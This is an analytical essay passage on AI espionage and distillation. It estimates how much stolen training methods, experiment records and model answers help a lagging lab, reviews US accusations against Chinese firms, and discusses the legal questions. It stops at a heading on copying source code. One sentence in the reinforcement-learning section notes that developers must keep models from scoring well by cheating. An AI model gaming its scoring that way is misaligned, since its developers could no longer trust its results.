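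Assessments of the AI 2027 scenario have found progress both slower and faster than it predicted. In early 2026, AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR's findings put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, and Mowshowitz's relies on a single company. A forecaster at FutureSearch, which had expected slower progress, wrote a year after first studying the scenario that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. None of these assessments tests the scenario's prediction of theft.

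AI 2027 appears to have overestimated how much compute leading models would need. It assumed that OpenBrain's public model would take 10²⁷ operations to train and the next one 4 × 10²⁷, while most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If that is right, a rival that knew the training method could make a comparable model with far less compute than AI 2027 assumed, and would have less need to steal the weights.

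## What stolen methods and research results give

A rival that learns how to train a model can go on to train better ones, but it cannot learn this from a stolen copy of a model. A developer's methods include its training recipe, which specifies the model's design and size, how many tokens to train it on, and how much to adjust the parameters at each stage. They also include how to prepare the data, such as where to find text, how to filter out poor or repeated passages, and how much computer code and mathematics to mix in. The files that Ding took from Google mostly described chips and the software that coordinates them, rather than these methods.

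Reinforcement-learning environments are a newer kind of secret. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a program scores the model's work. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and the scoring program. For example, an environment might contain a faulty program and checks that pass only when the model has repaired it. Developers need a great many environments and must make sure that models cannot score well by cheating. Because environments are software, a thief could use them with little change.

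This later training can matter more than pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Most of o3's advantage over GPT-4o therefore seems to have come from later training, and a spy who copied only the pretraining method would have missed most of that improvement.

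### What a failed experiment is worth

Developers find new methods by trying ideas, most of which fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), some innovations take a huge number of operations to develop, because researchers have to train large models, while others take few operations but need many chips at once.

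Epoch AI found that AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with far less compute than their American rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A laboratory that obtained a stolen record of results could therefore reduce its largest compute expense.

A laboratory might have ten promising changes to a recipe, of which exactly one works, and each test might take 10²³ operations and two weeks. If it tests the changes one at a time in random order, it needs an average of 5.5 tests to reach the right one. If it learns from a rival's notes that six of the ten fail, the average falls to 2.5, which saves 3 × 10²³ operations and six weeks. If it also learns which change works, it needs only one test to confirm it, and the saving rises to nine weeks. Records of failure are most useful to a laboratory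 that is short of chips, because one with enough chips to run all ten tests at once would save compute but no time.

Stolen records of failed experiments can also mislead. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that some changes developers use in very large models made small ones worse, and that the harm disappeared as the models grew. A record that an idea failed is reliable only if it gives the model's size and other settings. Without these, the receiver might discard an idea that would have worked.

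### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method is twice as efficient as an old one, a training run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method gives the same result as one of 2 × 10²⁵ operations with the old. Analysts can therefore express the value of a stolen method as a number of extra chips.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.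 The compute needed to reach a given level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, methods that are six months newer reduce the computation needed by a factor of 6^(6/12), or about 2.4. If two laboratories each use 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and the first has methods six months newer, the second would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to match it. Stealing the newer methods would help the second laboratory as much as having 2.4 times as many chips for that run.

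In the second case, a shortage of chips leaves a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute, so it needs methods ten times as efficient to keep level. If methods become six times as efficient each year, solving 6^t = 10 gives t ≈ 1.29 years, so its methods would have to be about 15 months ahead of the rival's. It cannot get that lead by stealing from the rival, because theft would at most give it the same methods.

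Both cases assume that efficiency grows at a steady rate, that the gains are the same at every scale, and that the receiver can use the methods at once. They also depend heavily on the figure of six. Ho and colleagues' results for individual model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and their central estimate rose to ninefold when they included only the models with the most efficient methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in older work. Its estimate is based on the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

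| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of a six-month gap in methods | Progress needed to offset a tenfold compute deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older work) | 1.7 times the compute | 25 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, main estimate) | 2.4 times | 15 months |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods) | 3 times | 13 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low end) | 4 times | 10 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high end) | 7.7 times | 7 months |

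The rate may also have changed since these estimates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. If better methods caused this, the figure for a six-month gap is now higher than 2.4. But loss also falls when developers use more compute, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

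A six-month lag between models does not necessarily mean a six-month gap in methods. Suppose a follower matches the leader's model of six months ago with half as much compute. Its methods are then twice as efficient as the leader's were at that time, which is 4.6 months of progress if efficiency grows sixfold a year. The remaining gap is only about 1.4 months, and closing it would make the follower's methods about 1.2 times as efficient. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta needed 30.8 million, on better chips, for a model that Sanderson and colleagues describe as comparable or worse. However, Meta was not the leader, and the American laboratories' newest methods may be well ahead of those behind their released models.

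### Whether small developers gain less

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the proportion often changes with scale. They removed modern improvements from a small language model to measure how much compute each one saved. Together these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

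They attributed most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The other change was a better rule for splitting a compute budget between a larger model and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could explain. The figure involves a long extrapolation, since none of their own models had more than about 29 million parameters.

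Other methods save compute at any scale. Sanderson and colleagues tested several and found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times even in small models. A thief with few chips would have good reason to look for methods of this kind.

The developers most likely to benefit from state espionage are also much larger than the ones in these experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵. If the factor grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, a laboratory with a tenth of the larger budget still gets a factor of about 3.1, so it loses much less of the gain than a university group would. The estimate of 2.4 for a six-month gap is therefore probably a little too high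 for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute, but roughly right for one with half.

### Secrets against a larger cluster

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that stealing American methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He assumed that efficiency was growing about 3.2-fold a year, with further gains from changes that let models make better use of abilities they already had. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead unless their secrets leaked, so the gap in methods could be equivalent to 10 to 100 times the compute. He thought American controls on chip exports might triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, an increase that leaked methods would offset if they tripled efficiency.

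He also made an argument that does not depend on these multiples. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought more compute would eventually stop producing better models. They would need a new approach, perhaps one in which models learn from their own attempts at problems. A country without it could not improve its models further, however many chips it had. The laboratories were already working on such an approach in 2024, so he thought they needed to protect their methods years before the weights of their most powerful models.

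Stolen methods would make a rival ten or 100 times as efficient only if the developer they came from had a long lead. At Aschenbrenner's rate, methods become ten times as efficient in two years and 100 times as efficient in four. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, those gains take 15 and 31 months. Chinese models trailed American ones by about four to six months in summer 2026, and a six-month gap amounts to a 1.8-fold difference in efficiency at his rate or a 2.4-fold difference at the higher one. The methods behind unreleased models could give a larger gain, but a tenfold gain would still require a gap of more than a year. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lag is short because the secrets leaked, as he had warned they would. Public evidence can't settle whether that is so, because followers can also keep up in several lawful ways.

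Recent statements by two Anthropic founders support his view that methods matter. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish made a similar point. He thought progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He also accepted that publishing the company's compute figures put it at some competitive disadvantage.

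Neither man was writing about espionage, and Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because developers use compute to discover better methods. Someone who steals a method gets the result of the victim's experiments without running them, but still has to run the experiments that lead to the next method, so most stolen methods bring a one-off gain.

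Some stolen research tools could give a rival a lasting advantage, though only until it would have developed such tools itself. If a laboratory has a reliable way to predict from small training runs how a change will work in a large one, a rival that copies the method can save compute on every later experiment. Software that schedules experiments or detects failing runs early would help in the same way.

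### How ideas spread without theft

Stealing a method saves a rival only the time it would have taken to learn it another way. Methods spread when researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to one another. Developers also release models whose weights anyone can study, often with a report on how they trained them. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from its results. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

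The spread of reasoning models is an even better comparison for Aschenbrenner's argument. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, which is the kind of new approach Aschenbrenner had wanted to keep from China. Within months, several other laboratories, including DeepSeek, released their own, some trained with several times less compute. No theft is known to have been involved. Learning that an approach works may be enough to make rivals assign their own researchers to it, which saves them effort on approaches that don't work.

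Stealing a method early can still save a rival a useful amount of time. Suppose a developer perfects a method in January and releases a model based on it in June. After the release, a rival needs five months to work out the method from the outside and three more to train its own model, so it finishes the following February. If it instead steals the method in January, it needs two months to check it and three to train the model, and finishes in June, eight months earlier. If it steals the method in June, it finishes in November, only three months earlier than it would have without the theft.

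How much time theft saves also depends on the material. The general idea behind a new model may spread through a few conversations, but the exact data mixture, the reinforcement-learning environments and the records of failure seldom appear in papers, and outsiders can't easily reconstruct them from a finished model. Aschenbrenner noted that the leading laboratories had largely stopped publishing their advances, which makes the lawful routes slower, although an employee who moves to a rival can still remember which ideas failed. Stealing broad ideas probably saves a few months, since rivals would have got them anyway. Stealing the details may save more time, but no published study has measured how much.

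### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI proposed testing whether copying can make up for a shortage of chips by asking whether the copied method helps a compute-poor laboratory more than a compute-rich one. If it doubles the efficiency of both, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

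Epoch AI doubted that the ordinary spread of ideas could close the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. American laboratories can read Chinese papers and study Chinese models as easily as Chinese laboratories can study American ones, and researchers move in both directions. Some of the most important methods, such as the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, so the laboratories with the most chips benefit most from them.

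Theft differs from the ordinary spread of methods because the victim already has the method and gains nothing when it is copied. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods six months older would have 1/24 of the leader's effective compute, a factor of 10 for compute multiplied by 2.4 for methods. Stealing the leader's methods would reduce the gap to a factor of 10, but no further, because the laboratory would still have a tenth of the compute. It could then train models equal to those the leader could have made 15 months earlier with its present compute. If the leader's compute has also been growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the lag is just under nine months.

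Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the tenfold difference in spending on compute, partly because that figure covers all of a company's compute, and the difference for individual training runs is smaller. A laboratory can also put an unusually large share of its chips into one important run, though this leaves fewer for research.

Records of experiments do better on Epoch AI's test than recipes do. A set of experiments that takes 10²⁴ operations uses 1 per cent of a research budget of 10²⁶ operations but 10 per cent of a budget of 10²⁵. The laboratory with the smaller budget might never have run them. If it steals the results, it can use that 10 per cent for new work, although it still cannot run as many new experiments as the leader.

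### Research judgement

A laboratory's productivity depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from carrying out tasks specified by others, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Stolen files help most with carrying out specified tasks. A recipe lists the settings that worked, but developing the next model will involve new questions. An experienced researcher can often guess whether a strange result is a programming error or a discovery, and whether a small gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger.

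Using even old results takes judgement, because improvements interact. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from each change they had tested separately, they got a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave a factor of only 7.9. A thief who combines a stolen technique with different methods may get less from it than the victim did, or nothing. The thief's engineers have to run further experiments to find out which parts work together on their own chips and data.

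The rapid imitation of o1 suggests that strong laboratories have enough judgement of their own to do this. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier for China's leading developers than it would be for a state with few experienced AI researchers. A state can also hire people who have this knowledge. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to a researcher who knew an American company's secrets.

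Hackers may also be able to steal more of this knowledge because, as Lohn warned, companies are writing it down for AI agents to use. Some people go further and keep "memory palaces", searchable word-for-word archives of their conversations, for an AI system to consult. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent files might record when to stop a failing training run, which test results to distrust and what the team tried last month. An intruder could copy these files and have its own agents search them, which would make unfamiliar material easier to understand.

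Lohn describes a trend but does not measure how much tacit knowledge companies have recorded this way. The files probably capture routine skills better than the choice of research problems, which people at OpenAI still made in 2026. They also go out of date as the laboratory changes its models and tools. A single theft would show the receiver how the laboratory worked at that time, while an intruder who stayed in its systems could keep collecting new results.

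## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without getting into its developer's systems. It questions the model through the service that paying customers use, saves the answers, and trains its own model on them. American officials now blame this practice, called distillation, more than any other for Chinese models being only a short way behind American ones.

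Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to work on image and speech recognition that Google researchers published in 2015. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She points out that developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

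### From question to new model

Engineers begin with a list of tasks in an area where their own model is weak, such as programming. They send the tasks to a stronger source model and store its answers. They throw out the bad answers, which is easiest in fields like programming, where code passes or fails its tests. They then use the remaining tasks and answers to train their model to predict the source model's answers token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. With enough examples, their model starts to handle new tasks of the same kind much as the source model would.

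A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times.

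*Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes how a source model can also remove errors from training data, write new practice tasks and mark another model's work during reinforcement learning. A simple program can mark arithmetic, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after a rewrite. The most valuable material is often the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so many American developers hide it from customers.

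Distillation does not require breaking into the developer's systems, because the service already sends answers to customers. The dispute is over who may buy access and what they may do with the answers.

### What the answers carry over

Training a model on another model's answers can make it look better than it is. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained several open models on answers from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. Human raters scored their answers about as highly as ChatGPT's own, but tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

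DeepSeek got much better results from copying reasoning, according to its January 2025 paper on R1. It used R1 to produce 800,000 examples and trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on them. That model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Alibaba model a long course of reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47 per cent. For a model of this size, copying therefore worked far better than reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all of its reasoning, so a company that sees only another developer's final answers would probably gain less.

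Imitation alone gives a model little chance of surpassing its source, because training rewards it for giving the same answers. Engineers can improve the odds by checking the source's answers and keeping only the correct ones. Suppose the source model solves a problem on 40 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. The new model therefore learns from better work than the source usually produces at the first try. Engineers can also draw on several source models and then add reinforcement learning. But problems that no source model ever solves yield no correct answers to learn from, and a developer must solve such problems to advance the frontier. DeepSeek's researchers likewise thought that going beyond existing models might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

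Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. Distillation replaces or shortens some stages of training, and the follower has to do the rest.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the receiver gets | A complete working model | Examples for training its own model |
| What it must already have | Chips to run the model | A strong model and chips to train it further |
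| Which models it can use | Any, including unreleased ones | Only those it can put questions to |
| What the owner can do afterwards | Nothing to disable the copy | Cut off the supply of new answers |

A rival can distil only a model it has access to, so distillation cannot eliminate the whole lag. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival then needs three months to collect answers and train on them, the rival is seven months behind even if distillation works perfectly. Some models never go on general sale. In April 2026 Lohn observed that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. As developers restrict their best models more in this way, rivals can gain less from distillation and more from stealing weights.

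### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

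Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the firms it accused and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. But it said that it had traced some accounts to individual researchers, and that other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training material they produced. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of that would be eight to 21 times as large as the set of worked examples used to train R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, though CNAS calls it larger "by orders of magnitude". The three companies' shares were very unequal. If each company's exchanges had the same average length, DeepSeek's contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens,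 less than R1's training examples, while MiniMax's contained at least 120 billion.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project. By September Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

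On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he thought the campaigns let them release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that models built on "such fragile foundations" might be unreliable.

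In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation to build Kimi K3. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

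### Checking the joint advisory

The broadest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued in September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategies and said it made development times "significantly shorter", but their summary gives no figure for the time saved.

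The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was core to the companies' progress. This is weak evidence, since a company can use a technique heavily without owing most of its progress to it. Some of the activity they describe was not distillation. MiniMax, for instance, used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyse its own software. This may well have sped up its research, as it would for any other customer.

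Some of the dates in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

Later versions of the Chinese models explain only part of this. DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before either American model came out. It released V3.2, a later version of V3, in December 2025 and could have trained it on both models' answers. But DeepSeek could not have collected Sonnet 4.5's answers by mid-2025 unless it had access months before the release. The agencies may have merged evidence from different periods into one list.

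Another weakness is that the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on, so Moonshot needed no deception to distil it. The broader charge does not depend on these entries, because American developers had already reported large campaigns. But the lists do not reliably show which American models contributed to which Chinese ones.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing V3's 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and stated in its technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

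The agencies wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes from government direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging distillation but not directing it. This is consistent with the Chinese government documents Reuters examined, which promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but contain no instruction to distil American models.

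State espionage requires someone to act on behalf of a government or for its benefit. On the public evidence, the six companies acted mainly for themselves, and the Chinese state gained because it can use their models. Their campaigns are therefore better evidence of what copying does for a developer that is behind than of what state espionage achieves.

### The Chinese reply and the sceptics

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its work on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train R1's base model might include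 text written by such models.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence for the accusations (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weak, because MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models. However, many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, so distilling their models usually requires no false accounts. SCSP considers authorisation the key distinction, since every major developer uses distillation.

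The sceptics' best argument is that Chinese developers have invented methods they could not have copied from another model's answers. In early 2024 DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another, so it doesn't need a separate model to estimate how good each should be. Later that year it published a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. Developers elsewhere have adopted both. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so closely, and warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft.

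Others think distillation matters more. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on it if it were not worthwhile. It adds that China has few firms that supply expert-written examples and reinforcement-learning environments, so Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) studied Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. He identified step-by-step reasoning as the main target because it is the most expensive ability to develop. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that distilled o1 warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

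Both positions can be right, because original research can lower the cost of training on any set of examples, while distillation supplies better examples. It is harder to say how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation.

### How many months it saves

A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has measured publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on particular tests, but these results may not hold for the largest models.

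Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on tests of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because programming and science problems are well suited to it. Companies with few chips could also produce it by concentrating on the skills that customers pay for, so the comparison does not settle whether distillation is the cause.

The most specific estimate reportedly comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. According to The News International, in October 2026 they put the company's lag behind the best American models at roughly three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if they completely lost the ability to distil. Distillation would therefore be saving them three to six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit, but the two articles appeared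 a day apart and may draw on the same estimate. DeepSeek's researchers are well placed to judge, but The News International does not explain how they reached the figure or how it learned of it.

Z.AI did not release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November as planned. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better defences against distillation had contributed to the delay. Late that month Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size. If so, this is rough evidence that Z.AI could still make progress through its own engineering.

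New chip rules make this test hard to interpret. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed American licences to rent large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies as facing this restriction and the loss of distillation at the same time. If the lag grows in 2027, observers will therefore be unable to attribute it to the loss of distillation alone.

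Distillation does little to reduce the need for chips. If the source model has 100 billion active parameters, generating 400 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶. Getting the answers from American servers therefore saves a follower little computation, and mainly saves it the research needed to build a model that could give such answers. Moonshot, which the agencies accuse of using large amounts of Claude data for Kimi K3, still trained that model on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell chips, according to three people who spoke to The Information. Moonshot needs more of these chips for the model's successor.

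A saving of three to six months would shorten the lag only while the follower kept getting new answers. Each American release makes the old answers less valuable, so the follower has to collect new ones. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefits can also build up, because a better model is a better starting point for developing the next one. CNAS similarly argues that stronger models produce better training data, which produces stronger models.

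According to SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about nine by November 2025. The agencies say that distillation campaigns were under way throughout 2025. If the benefits of distillation had built up faster than American developers were improving, the gap should have kept shrinking. It might have widened further without the campaigns, and the index cannot be used to separate distillation from other causes. But nothing in the index suggests that distillation has made Chinese research lastingly faster than American research.

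In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have no better answers to copy and would have to rely on what they could develop at home to make further progress.

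### Whether distillation is theft

No American law clearly forbids distillation, though American officials often call it theft. Lohn told the congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the practice breaks the economic espionage law under which prosecutors charged Ding, the main law against computer intrusion, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

The companies' best-established complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce against a company whose assets are in China.

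A claim for theft of trade secrets would depend on how the follower got the answers. American law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation, but allows people to work out how a product was made by studying it. A developer could argue that using false accounts is misrepresentation. The accused company could reply that it only studied answers that the developer sells to the public, and that these are not secret. Toner suggests a narrower claim, that distillation might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

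Copyright helps the developers less, because American law protects only works with a human author. CyberScoop points out that their position is also awkward, since artists, authors and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission.

Congress has considered making the law clearer. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign entities that distil American models without authorisation. Lohn thought the Senate's version might help make unauthorised distillation explicitly illicit, but doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter it.

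The two governments discussed the question in Chengdu in July. American commerce officials warned that some of the companies' conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where such theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments.

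## Prototypes and source code from virtual-reality and chip firms

Distillation requires only a model's answers, but a rival that wants to copy a headset needs the device itself or the files used to make it. The device may be easy to buy. Apple has sold its Vision Pro headset for $3,500 since February 2024. Stealing the hardware makes sense mainly before the product goes on sale, and then it gives engineers a head start of at most the time left until release.

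### What engineers learn from taking a headset apart

Engineers who open a headset can see most of its physical design. They can measure the lenses, count the cameras and note where each one points, identify the displays and any standard chips, and work out how the designers fitted everything into a small space without the device overheating. This spares them from trying layouts that do not work. If the device is a prototype, though, they may copy parts that the developer later drops.

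They learn much less about the software, which is usually stored as machine instructions and often encrypted. They also learn little about calibration. No two headsets leave the factory exactly alike, so the maker measures each one and stores corrections in it. These must be precise, because an error of a tenth of a degree in a camera's recorded direction would make the software draw an object two metres away about 3.5 millimetres out of place. A stolen prototype contains the corrections for that one unit, but not the equipment or procedure needed to calibrate others.

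Engineers cannot tell from a single device what share of the units made is usable. If a display costs $100 to make and 80 per cent of them work, each working display costs $125. If a rival's copies also cost $100 each but only 20 per cent work, each working copy costs $500, even though it looks identical to the original under a microscope. To learn how the original maker reached 80 per cent, the rival needs the maker's production records or help from its suppliers or staff.

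### Copying source code

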